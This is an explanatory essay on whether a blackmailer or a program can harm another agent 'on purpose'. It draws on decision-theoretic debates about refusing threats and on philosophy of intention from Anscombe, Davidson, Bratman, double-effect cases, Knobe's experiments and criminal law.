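# Acting on purpose to minimise another agent's utility, and whether source code can do it

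## Where does the question come from?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results depend on chance or on what other agents do. Threats are one of its puzzles. A blackmailer warns that something bad will happen unless the victim pays. Paying looks rational because it is less bad for the victim than the threatened outcome, yet nobody has much reason to threaten a person who never pays. Some decision theorists conclude that a rational agent should ignore threats. One of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

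Anyone who follows this advice needs a way to tell threats from other unwelcome conduct, such as hard bargaining or building a road where somebody doesn't want one. One proposal is that a threatener harms the victim on purpose. But the same theorists often model agents as computer programs, and it is unclear what it would mean for a program to do harm on purpose when it does what its code makes it do.

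The question came up in an exchange on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The exchange started from the more practical question of whether a blackmailer can defeat a commitment to refuse blackmail by committing to blackmail anyway.

### Why refusal seems to pay

The questioner's example is a newly elected mayor with many dark secrets, which plenty of people hope to exploit. The mayor goes on a livestream and has a hypnotist implant the suggestion never to give in to blackmail. In the story nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion, so every would-be blackmailer who thinks the matter through gives up. The questioner attached these payoffs:

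| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | target −10, blackmailer 20 | target −100, blackmailer −1 |
| No blackmail | target 0, blackmailer 0 | target 0, blackmailer 0 |

The numbers are utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to each of the target's numbers turns 0, −10 and −100 into 100, 90 and 0 without changing the target's choices.

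An agent that is unsure what an act will lead to can calculate the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the blackmailer thinks the target will give in with probability *p*. Blackmail then has expected utility 20*p* − (1 − *p*), or 21*p* − 1, and leaving the target alone has utility 0. Blackmail is therefore worth trying whenever *p* is above 1/21, a little under 5 per cent.

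A target who decides on the spot will give in, because giving in yields −10 and refusing yields −100. The blackmailer foresees this and gets 20. Blackmailing a target who is certain to refuse would leave the blackmailer with −1 instead of 0, so no blackmail takes place and the target also gets 0. The refuser does better overall, although refusing is the worse reply to any blackmail that does arrive. The refusal has to be very firm, because on these figures a target who gives in one time in ten is still worth blackmailing.

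In a review of Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats blackmail as a standard case in which it would be better to be irrational. In his example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion. If Donald exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out and both suffer, so he does better to pay. Stormy knows this, so she has a reason to blackmail him. She would have no such reason if Donald were the sort of person who exposes blackmailers even when he suffers for it.

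### Policies and commitments

The mayor is protected by a policy, meaning a rule for what a system does in each situation it may meet. "Refuse whenever someone blackmails me" is a policy, and it works by deterring blackmailers, so the situation it covers never arises. A single decision to refuse, made after the blackmailer has called, would come too late to deter anyone.

A policy helps only if the agent will stick to it. Pruss (2015) discusses this problem for causal decision theory, the view that an agent should pick the act with the best effects from the moment of choice onwards. Such an agent is open to blackmail. Pruss considers a victim, Patrick, who would benefit from adopting a policy of refusal beforehand. But Patrick could drop the policy once the blackmail arrives, and he would then do better by dropping it, so he is exposed again. He needs a commitment, a policy that he fixes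 in advance and carries out even when it is no longer the best act at the time. The hypnotist gives him one. In a simple model that Pruss sketches, making a commitment changes a person's own utility function, so a committed Patrick who refuses would again be doing what he prefers.

Blackmailers need commitments too, but the mayor's payoff table doesn't show this because it treats blackmailing and carrying out the threat as one choice, which gives the blackmailer no chance to back down. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, gives an example in which the two are separate. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's fortune but costs her $500, and she tells him she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. If Alice waits until Bob refuses to decide whether to press the button, she won't press it, because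 she would end up with $9,500 instead of $10,000. If Bob knows this, he won't pay.

The questioner also supposed that "sufficiently intelligent / coherent" agents could do without hypnotists. This idea comes from logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two of the ideas behind it. In policy selection, the agent evaluates whole policies instead of single acts. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a given computation had a different output.

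LaVictoire et al. (2014) give the example of a prisoner's dilemma between two players, Row and Column, who reason alike. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because Column will make the same choice as Row, each gets 2 if Row cooperates and 1 if Row defects, so Row should cooperate on this reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter called this argument "superrationality" and thought it worked as long as each player knew the other had similar ability. LaVictoire et al. note that decision theorists dispute this.

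In the blackmail case, the idea is that a blackmailer who predicts the mayor's choice is working out what the mayor's decision procedure will output. If the output is "refuse", the prediction will be "refuse" too. A mayor who reasons this way can act as though they had been committed to refusing all along.

### The blackmailer commits as well

In the second half of the question, anti-blackmail hypnosis has become so popular that every new mayor undergoes it. On election night, the latest winner, who has not yet been hypnotised, receives a video. It shows the local crime boss under hypnosis, accepting the suggestion to blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor has been hypnotised too.

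The bottom row of the table has now gone. The mayor can give in and get −10, or go ahead with the treatment and get −100. The boss has done to the mayor what earlier mayors did to their blackmailers. The position is easier to see if the players choose policies instead of acts:

| | Blackmails only if payment is likely | Blackmails regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Target takes the better reply at the time | target −10, blackmailer 20 | target −10, blackmailer 20 |
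| Target always refuses | target 0, blackmailer 0 | target −100, blackmailer −1 |

Two of these four combinations are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by switching policy alone. Either the target always refuses and the blackmailer never blackmails, or the blackmailer always blackmails and the target pays. Each side wants the other to treat its policy as fixed, which is why the questioner asked whether the first to make a credible public commitment wins. Acting as if it had committed earlier does not obviously help either side, since both can do it.

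The same argument had taken place on the forum years before, in the comments on Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), a joking set of rules for villainous AIs. Yudkowsky expected that agents using his version of logical decision theory would end up with no blackmail. A commenter called Psy-Kosh replied that a blackmailer could reason the same way as its victims and become an always-blackmail bot, so that they would gain nothing by refusing. Psy-Kosh agreed that a world full of such blackmailers and stubborn victims would be bad for everyone, but could not see how the theory would avoid it.

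Yudkowsky answered that the side that does nothing has the advantage. A wise agent ignores ordinary blackmail, blackmail from someone who has resolved to disregard that refusal, and so on through every further level. If the agent would give in at any level, blackmailers will work at that level. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked what happens if the world simply contains many "stupid" blackmailers who blackmail everyone all day and never get paid, and whether they differ at all from an unfair law of physics. Yudkowsky saw no reason for them to exist unless they believed that somebody would give in.

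Suppose that each target meets one potential blackmailer, and that a fraction *q* of blackmailers go ahead regardless of the target's policy. A target who always refuses can expect −100*q*, while one who gives in attracts every blackmailer and gets −10, so refusing is better only if *q* is below one in ten. Yudkowsky's answer is therefore partly a prediction that few blackmailers will go ahead regardless, and a target with good evidence that theirs will cannot rely on it.

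A more recent LessWrong question, *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, gives a reason why a calculating blackmailer might go ahead regardless. It quotes Yudkowsky on a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100. He argues that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, meaning a player whose move does not depend on anyone else's. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock with Nuke, because the rock cannot respond. An agent therefore gains from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He makes one exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding.

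The questioner claims to be such an opponent, with a good motive, because nuking the occasional rock keeps the other victims convinced that surrender is their best option. How well this works depends on how much the blackmailer loses by punishing a refuser. In the mayor's game, the blackmailer loses 1 when an attempt fails and gains 20 when one succeeds, so one success offsets twenty failures. Alice loses $500 each time she presses her button and gains $1,000 when someone pays, so one payment offsets only two presses. The blackmailer loses in both games if no victim ever pays, which is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind.

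### Harm "on purpose"

An agent that means to ignore threats must also be able to recognise them. To discuss this, the participants in the mayor exchange turned to *planecrash*, a very long work of fiction that Yudkowsky wrote as Iarwain on a role-playing forum, mostly with an author called lintamande. *Rational actors don't respond to threats*, a LessWrong discussion of the story, mentions a scene in which Keltham, who comes from a carefully organised world called dath ilan, argues that a person who must choose between handing over their shoes and suffering a broken arm should fight back, although the broken arm is worse.

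A reader in that discussion first thought the scene showed Keltham making a mistake. On this reading, dath ilan has worked hard to create an equilibrium in which refusing threats is sensible, and Keltham fails to grasp that the game is different elsewhere. Much later in the story, the same reader decided that refusing threats was a considered philosophical position and important to the plot, though the authors had not yet fully explained it. The reader's first reaction still has force, because the case for refusal depends on what the people making threats expect.

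A participant in the mayor exchange, drawing mostly on *planecrash*, summarised the position by defining a threat as a case in which someone will, counterfactually, "purposefully minimize someone else's utility function". The wording is the participant's own, so its faults may not be Yudkowsky's. "Counterfactually" means that the harm may never happen, since the crime boss releases the secrets only if the mayor refuses. "Minimize" is shorthand for lowering the number that the mayor's utility function assigns to the outcome, in this case from 0 to −100, without changing the function itself. Releasing blackmail material would count as carrying out a threat, but building a road through someone's home would not if the builder merely found that route slightly better than going around.

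Another participant asked what "purposefully" could mean, objecting that "the source code just does stuff." Source code is the program text that determines a policy, and different texts can determine the same policy. One program might print "refuse" whatever message it receives. Another might spend an hour comparing payoffs and then print "refuse" every time. A programmer could explain each step of either program without mentioning a purpose. The objection matters because the players in this literature are often programs. LaVictoire et al. trace the study of games between programs that read each other's source code to Ken Binmore in 1987, and Yudkowsky's argument about rocks also allows for such players.

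The reply was that an agent harms someone "on purpose" when it does something conditional on the other agent's disvaluing it. Its author gave the example of a builder who sends an interstellar highway through an inhabited planet. If the builder does this because it is the fastest route, they are not minimising anyone's utility on purpose, however much the inhabitants mind. They are doing so if they take that route only because the inhabitants mind, and would have gone around the planet if the inhabitants had minded that instead. The author added, less confidently, that a builder who wants to deprive the inhabitants of their planet, or to provoke some useful reaction, also fails to meet the condition if they would have done the same to people who did not care. This definition does not mention an inner state, so it can apply to a program as readily as to a person.

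### Three issues in one

The exchange mixes three separate issues. One is what it means for anyone, including humans, to do something on purpose. When the crime boss publishes the mayor's secrets, the mayor suffers and the local newspaper sells more copies. The boss may foresee both effects, but only the mayor's suffering is part of the reason for publishing. An account of purpose must include an explanation of this difference, and conditional dependence on the victim's dislike is only one possible explanation.

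Whether source code can have purposes is a separate question. Someone might know exactly what it means for a crime boss to have a purpose and still doubt that a program has any. They might also come to doubt that the boss does, since the boss's brain follows physical laws as strictly as a computer follows its program.

It is also unclear whether purpose distinguishes threats from everything else. In the 2012 thread, a commenter brought up minds that punish wrongdoers because they want justice, not to change anyone's behaviour. Such minds harm people on purpose, yet Yudkowsky agreed that this differs from blackmail. The mayor exchange ran into a different problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who rejects an unfair split seems to do so because the proposer will mind losing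 the money, but Yudkowsky does not regard this as a threat. Asked why not, the person who gave the highway example called it a good question and could not tell whether the definition covered such a refusal.

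## When is a harm done by a person intended?

The mayor's suffering is an intended effect of publishing the secrets, meaning that it is part of the crime boss's reason for publishing them, either as the end or as a means to it. The newspaper's extra sales are only a foreseen side effect. Most people agree on easy cases like this one, but philosophers disagree about what makes an effect intended rather than merely foreseen. A definition of purposeful harm that fails for people is unlikely to work for programs.

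### A question the agent can answer

A simple way to learn what people are doing on purpose is to ask them why they are doing it. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) uses this question to define intentional actions as those to which "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting.

Anscombe saw that the definition risks being circular, since nobody can explain the relevant sense of "Why?" without already knowing what a reason for acting is. Someone who knocks a cup off a table may explain that a face at the window made them jump, which answers the question with a cause rather than a reason. A reason also doesn't have to be something the act will achieve. "He killed my father" refers to the past and is still a reason for killing a man. Anscombe thought revenge differs from a mere cause because it involves ideas of good and harm.

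Anscombe distinguished intentional actions from others partly by whether the agent rejects the question "Why are you doing that?" An agent who answers "I didn't know I was doing that" rejects the question, while one who answers "for no particular reason" does not. The same act can be described in many ways, and an agent may accept the question under one description and reject it under another. For example, a man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank is Smith's or that the saw is squeaking.

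Anscombe's best-known example is a man who pumps water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and their deaths may bring better rulers to power. The teaching essay *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, considers what he is doing under several descriptions. If asked why he is poisoning the household, he can answer that he wants better people in power, so he is poisoning them intentionally. If asked why he is tapping out a rhythm with the pump handle, he answers that he hadn't noticed, so he isn't doing that intentionally.

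Anscombe then changed the case so that the man knows about the poison but answers, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." If he is telling the truth, the poisoning is not intentional by her definition. She did not think his word settles the matter, though, because his conduct can show that he is lying. Pumping must really be his usual job, and he must not do anything outside that job that helps the poisoning and that he cannot otherwise explain.

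In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien calls this approach strikingly social because it begins with one person asking another a question. It can still apply to creatures that cannot reply. Anscombe, for example, explained a cat's crouching and slinking along by saying that it is stalking a bird. She also denied that "intentional" refers to an extra feature that accompanies an act. If she is right, we should not expect to find purpose as a separate step in a person's behaviour, and failing to find such a step in a program does little to show that the program lacks purpose.

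### Causes of the right kind

Suppose the boss has hated the mayor for years but finally publishes the secrets because a newspaper offers a good price. If asked why, the boss can truthfully answer "for the money". Some fact must make this answer true, even though the hatred was also a reason to publish.

Donald Davidson thought the difference lies in what caused the act. In a 1963 essay, which opens the collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he argued that a reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards acts of a certain kind, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing fancy, and a belief that the act is of that kind. A person can have such a reason and perform the act, yet not perform it for that reason. To act for a reason is to act because of it, and Davidson saw no better way to explain this "because" than as ordinary causation. He was defending this view against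 several philosophers of the time, including Anscombe.

Like Anscombe, Davidson held that a reason explains an action under a particular description. In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The man does one thing, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

The causal account has trouble with cases in which a desire causes the desired result, but not in the way the agent planned. Davidson borrowed one such case from Daniel Bennett. A would-be killer shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The killer wanted the death and caused it, yet it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that events must follow, at least roughly, the course that the agent had reasoned out. The killer had planned for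 the bullet to kill the victim and had not considered a stampede, so under Armstrong's proposal he did not kill the victim intentionally.

A person's desire and belief can cause the very movement they would justify without the person intending it, as Davidson's own example shows. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls, but the climber never chose to let go. Adding a further desire, to loosen the grip, does not help, because that desire too might work by unnerving him.

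The boss might want to expose the mayor so much that their hands shake and they press the wrong button, sending the file to the newspaper. The desire for the harm would then have caused the harm, but the boss would not have sent the file on purpose. Davidson held that attitudes must cause an action to count as the agent's reasons for it, but he despaired of spelling out how they must cause it. *On deviant causal chains*, a later reply to the problem, argues that a theory of action needs no general criterion for excluding such cases. That may be enough for judging people, since observers can usually tell a slip of the hand from a decision. It is less satisfactory for anyone who wants a definition that applies to unfamiliar systems.

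### Intention as part of a plan

Davidson first hoped to explain intention entirely through beliefs, desires and their effects, but later came to think intending was the basic notion. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that an intention is a distinct mental state. People decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they like equally well, and then make other decisions to fit. This makes intentions subject to demands that don't apply to desires. For example, someone who knows there is time for only one may reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend both.

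Unlike an expectation, an intention also leads the agent to look for means and guides the agent's conduct when the time comes. In Bratman's example, a runner expects a marathon to wear down a pair of sneakers. If the runner intends to be at the track by nine, the runner will think about how to get there. But the runner does not look for ways to wear down the sneakers, and does not normally check during the race whether they are wearing down.

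Bratman thought a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. The runner does not intend to wear down the sneakers, but if they are a family heirloom and the runner consciously notes the damage while running, people may well say that the runner ruined them intentionally, and Bratman agreed. In his second example, a skilled player plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that nobody can hit both targets, and the player knows this. If the player hits the first target through skill, the player hits it intentionally. But the player can't have intended to hit it, because the player would then have to intend to hit the second target too, and it would be irrational to intend both while knowing that they cannot both happen.

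"Intended" describes a state of mind that explains further reasoning and conduct. In Bratman's view, "intentionally" also helps people pick out what an agent should answer for, so it covers some side effects too. A definition of threats that relies on someone "purposefully" lowering another's utility needs the narrower notion, "intended". Otherwise, every builder who knowingly puts a road through somebody's home would be carrying out a threat.

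### The two bombers

Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes Bratman's example of two bomber pilots who differ in little except their plans. Both want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to terrorise the population by killing the children inside. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will destroy the school next door. He has worried about the children and decided that the military gain outweighs their deaths. The same children die in either case, but Terror Bomber intends their deaths as a means, while Strategic Bomber foresees them as a side effect.

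On Bratman's account, the pilots would differ in how they plan. If the enemy evacuated the school, Terror Bomber's plan would fail and he would have to find other victims. Strategic Bomber could carry on and would presumably be relieved. Their feelings about the children would not distinguish them, since Terror Bomber may hate what he is doing.

The doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral philosophy, gives this difference moral weight. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Anscombe relied on the distinction in "Mr Truman's Degree", her protest against Oxford honouring Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombings. She wrote that choosing to kill the innocent as a means is always murder. Attacking munitions factories and dockyards is not necessarily murder,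 even when the attacker is sure that some innocent people will die, but it can be if the attacker is unscrupulous about the possibilities. One can accept that the two bombers have different intentions without agreeing that the difference matters so much morally, and only the difference in intention bears on whether a harm is purposeful.

### How close is too close?

A clever enough description can recast almost any means as a side effect. Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, applied this to the terror bomber, who does not need anyone to die. The bomber's plan requires only that the civilians seem dead until the war is over, so it would still succeed if they came back to life afterwards.

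Philippa Foot gave an example in which it sounds absurd to deny that a harm was intended. A party of cave explorers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave. Flood water is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Suppose they use it and explain that they never meant to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot thought any defender of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to state the rule for rejecting it. If a result counts as intended whenever it is "close" enough to what the agent literally aims at, the defender has to define closeness.

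*Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) examines Warren Quinn's attempt to do without the notion. Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further a purpose precisely through their involvement. Terror Bomber does this to the children whether or not he strictly needs them dead. Strategic Bomber does not, because the children's presence is no use to him. Quinn also required that the agent violate one of the victim's rights.

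The critics replied with a story about a small lie. Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library and would feel awkward with Sam sitting nearby. He falsely tells Sam that there is music at the coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on his way there. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and contributed to his death, yet nobody would class him with Terror Bomber. Quinn could answer that the harm must come from the very aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent. Jack needed Sam out of the library, and Sam's death came from the drive instead. But Terror Bomber needed the children only to seem dead, so by the same reasoning their actual deaths would be incidental too, and the revised test brings back the problem of closeness.

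Requiring that the agent foresee the harm rules out the lie to Sam. The seeming deaths are harder to rule out, and blackmail raises a similar problem. When the boss publishes the secrets to keep other targets frightened, the plan requires only that those targets believe the mayor has suffered. The boss might be just as satisfied with a convincing fake. It would be perverse to conclude that a boss who really ruins the mayor does so by accident, but the example shows that "aiming at a loss of utility" needs a rule for what counts as part of the aim, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

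### What people count as intentional

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested ordinary judgements about intentional action on 78 people in a public park in Manhattan. Some, chosen at random, read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The rest read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

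The chairman's reason for acting is the same in both versions. Yet 82 per cent of people who read the harm version said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read the help version said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending a squad up a hill. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said the lieutenant had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 70 per cent said he had not done so intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave the agents 4.8 on average in blame for the bad effects and 1.4 in praise for the good ones. The more praise or blame people assigned, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

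*Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, by Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, reports that later researchers reproduced the asymmetry with different stories, languages and populations. Researchers disagree about its cause. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that do not. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman offered one of the second kind. They suggested that people say "intentionally" because a denial would sound like an excuse. If so, the answers reveal little about the concept, and the asymmetry should fade once people can blame the chairman in some other way.

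In a study reported in 2021, Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood asked people to rate the statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserves blame. People agreed with it about as much as with the plain statement that he had not helped the environment intentionally. Sytsma and colleagues objected that people may have accepted the longer statement because it blamed him, without agreeing that he did not harm the environment intentionally. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that covered every combination of intention and blame. About 52 per cent ranked first the statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, while 21 per cent ranked first the one that blamed him but denied the intention. In a further study of 250 people, ratings hardly changed when participants could see all four statements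 instead of one. These were small samples of people who had come for a free personality test, but the results are not what the excuse theory predicts.

Whichever explanation is right, people calling a harm "intentional" is poor evidence that the harm was part of anyone's reason for acting. The builder of the interstellar highway, who flattens an inhabited planet because the route is fastest, is in the same position as the chairman. Many people would probably call that destruction intentional, although the builder would have gone ahead even if the inhabitants had not minded. Under Bratman's distinction between "intended" and "intentionally", the builder can harm the inhabitants intentionally without intending to harm them.

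### Purpose and knowledge in criminal law

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, uses separate terms to make this distinction. A person causes a result purposely if it is their "conscious object" to cause it, and knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. Terror Bomber kills purposely, while Strategic Bomber kills knowingly if he is practically certain that his bombing will kill the people in the school. The chairman harms the environment knowingly.

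For many crimes, the difference between purpose and knowledge has no effect on guilt. Under the Code, killing someone either purposely or knowingly is murder, unless a justification or mitigating circumstance applies, so a court can avoid much of the problem of closeness. The explorers with the dynamite may insist that the man's death was never their object, but they were practically certain he would die, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove more than that. The theorist who wants to ignore threats cannot treat knowledge as enough, because a competitor who opens a better shop across the street, knowing that the old one will fail, would then be in the same position as a blackmailer.

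### Intending harm only if refused

A blackmailer plans to harm the victim only if the victim doesn't pay, and would much rather have the money. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court considered whether someone can intend to hurt a person while hoping not to.

François Holloway and an accomplice stole cars at gunpoint. The federal carjacking statute covered only people who took a car "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The accomplice testified that they planned to take the cars without hurting the drivers, but that he would have used his gun if one of them had given him a hard time. The court held, by seven votes to two, that this was enough. Prosecutors must show that when the defendant demanded or took the car, he intended to kill or seriously harm the driver if necessary. An empty threat would not be enough, even though it might frighten the driver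 just as much.

Justice Scalia dissented on the ground that "intent", without qualification, does not normally cover a purpose that depends on a real condition. This has some force as a point about usage, since a carjacker who expects every driver to hand over the keys would not naturally say "I intend to shoot someone tonight". But the dissent concerns the meaning of the unqualified word, and nobody denied that people can have conditional plans such as "shoot if the driver resists".

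The majority could cite older cases that look even more like extortion. In 1912 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the conviction of Connors, a union organiser who had aimed a gun at a worker and threatened to kill him unless he took off his overalls and stopped work. The jury could find an intent to kill even though Connors would not have fired if the worker had complied. Under the Model Penal Code, too, a conditional purpose counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. For example, someone who plans to take a coat only if it is their own has no purpose to steal.

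Bratman treats conditional intentions as ordinary elements of plans, and adds that an intention to do something if a condition holds is also realised when the condition fails. A boss who intends to publish if the mayor refuses, and who then gets paid, has carried out the whole plan. The harm was part of that plan from the start, because the prospect of it made the mayor pay. A boss who is bluffing sends the same message but does not intend to publish if the mayor refuses.

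Shooting a driver who resists gets the carjacker the car, but publishing the secrets after a refusal does not get the boss the money. The legal rule does not account for this difference. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) discusses a sharper version of the boss's problem, in which a defender must really intend a retaliation that they would have no reason to carry out.

### What an account for programs must reproduce

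A definition of purposeful harm that covers programs must classify these human cases correctly before anyone relies on it for new ones. Like the question "Why?", it must pick out whether the harm, under some description available to the agent, is part of the reason for the act. It cannot require a sincere answer to that question, since the cat gives none and the man at the pump may lie. A program that releases a file without representing whose secrets are in it resembles the man who does not know that the plank he is sawing is Smith's.

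The harm must also come about through that reason in the right way. If a program computes how much the mayor would suffer, and the size of the number causes a memory fault that sends the file, the program, like the climber, has not done the harm on purpose. One useful sign of a purpose, described by Bratman, is that the agent looks for means, adjusts when they fail and rules out options that would defeat the plan. Terror Bomber, unlike Strategic Bomber, pursues the harm in this way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, express a related idea mathematically by asking whether the agent would still have acted if the act had no influence on the outcome.

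The definition should not depend on how bad the harm is or how much an observer blames the agent for it, or it will repeat the pattern in Knobe's surveys. It must also specify which descriptions of the harm count as part of the aim, so that a program is not excluded because it aims only at the appearance of a loss. And it must apply to instructions that never run. The line of code that would publish the secrets may go unused for years because every target pays, while a bluffing program sends the same demands but contains no such line.

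## Can something that only runs code have purposes?

The person who objected that source code "just does stuff" could agree with all these verdicts on climbers, bombers and carjackers and still doubt that they carry over to a program. The argument behind the objection has two premises:

1. A program's instructions fully explain what it does.
2. If instructions fully explain what something does, purposes play no part in explaining it.

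It follows that purposes never explain what a program does. A purpose that never affected behaviour would hardly be a purpose, so programs seem to have none.

### What the instructions explain

When a chess program moves its queen, anyone with the source code, the contents of the memory and enough patience can work through the instructions and arrive at the same move. The first premise is therefore close to the truth, but as Dennett (1971) pointed out in *Intentional Systems*, predictions from a program hold only if the computer does not break down. Predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing requires looking at its physical state. This exception doesn't support the view that machines have purposes, because the laws of physics don't involve purposes either.

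The premise is weaker when we ask about more than a single move. The instructions explain why the queen moved, but not why the program contains those instructions instead of others. Tracing each move separately also does not show what the moves have in common. Some philosophers have looked for a machine's purposes in its history, and others in the pattern of its behaviour.

### The man on the ladder

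If physics can fully explain what a brain does, the second premise threatens people's purposes as well. Malcolm (1968) followed this reasoning to its conclusion in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*. He imagined a complete science of the nervous system that could predict every bodily movement except those caused by outside forces. Its laws would specify which movement an organism of a given structure makes whenever it is in a given state, without referring to desires or intentions.

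In Malcolm's example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder. The everyday explanation is that he wants the hat back and believes he has to climb to get it. The imagined science would explain the same climb by the state of his nerves. Malcolm thought these explanations conflict. If the state of the man's nerves was enough to send him up the ladder, he would have gone up in the same way without intending to get his hat, so that intention was not why he climbed. Malcolm concluded that if such a science is true, people have no purposes. He added that nobody could then assert it, since asserting is an intentional act.

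Anyone who uses the argument against programs must accept this conclusion about people, deny that physics fully explains the brain, or find a fault in the second premise. The claim that the man would have climbed anyway is the most doubtful step. If his intention depends on the state of his brain, without the intention his brain would have been in some other state, and he might have stayed on the ground.

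Malcolm considered a version of this reply in which the intention is a brain process. He thought it was meaningless to look for an intention's location in the brain. But the reply requires only an assumption weaker than identity, that the man could not have lacked the intention while everything else about him and his surroundings stayed the same.

One correct explanation of a program's behaviour doesn't rule out another. Suppose a program sorting a list of names moves Adams above Baker. It does this because an instruction swaps the contents of two memory cells, and also because the program sorts alphabetically. A program that sorted by age would have different instructions and might have left the names where they were.

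Jaegwon Kim reopened Malcolm's question in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*. He became known for the principle that one event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. The explanations of the sorting program satisfy this principle because they are not independent. The program's instructions make it one that sorts alphabetically.

A worry remains that a brain state moves the muscles through its chemistry alone, so what the state is about makes no difference. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) rejected the assumption that the causal powers of such states must depend only on their local microstructure, and denied that the worry would follow even if the assumption were true.

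The second premise is therefore false as a general rule. A complete explanation of what a program does in terms of its instructions leaves open whether the program has purposes. This does not prove that any program has them, since sorting names alphabetically need not be a purpose.

### Chess computers and thermostats

Dennett's answer starts from three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of nature to the system's physical state. Taking the design stance means assuming that the system will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act on those beliefs and desires.

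In 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent did better by working out the best move and expecting the computer to make it. Most chess positions allow many legal moves but only a few good ones, so this method rules out most legal moves even when it does not identify a single one.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires. The obvious objection is that this definition includes far too many things, such as a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. One could even predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excluded the lectern because anyone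 making this prediction already knows that it will stay put, and chooses its beliefs and desires to fit.

That answer seems to make purposes depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, and Martians who could track every particle could likewise predict people. Dennett replied that Martians who relied on this alone would miss a real, objective pattern. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares in General Motors, without seeing that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Although an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, its success in predicting behaviour is an objective matter.

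The computer scientist John McCarthy made a related point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He thought that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definition that settles every conceivable case destroys a useful concept for no good reason.

Dennett put the thermostat at the bottom of a scale. Its control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. If it could also see people shivering, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the weather stripping, it would suit fewer other jobs.

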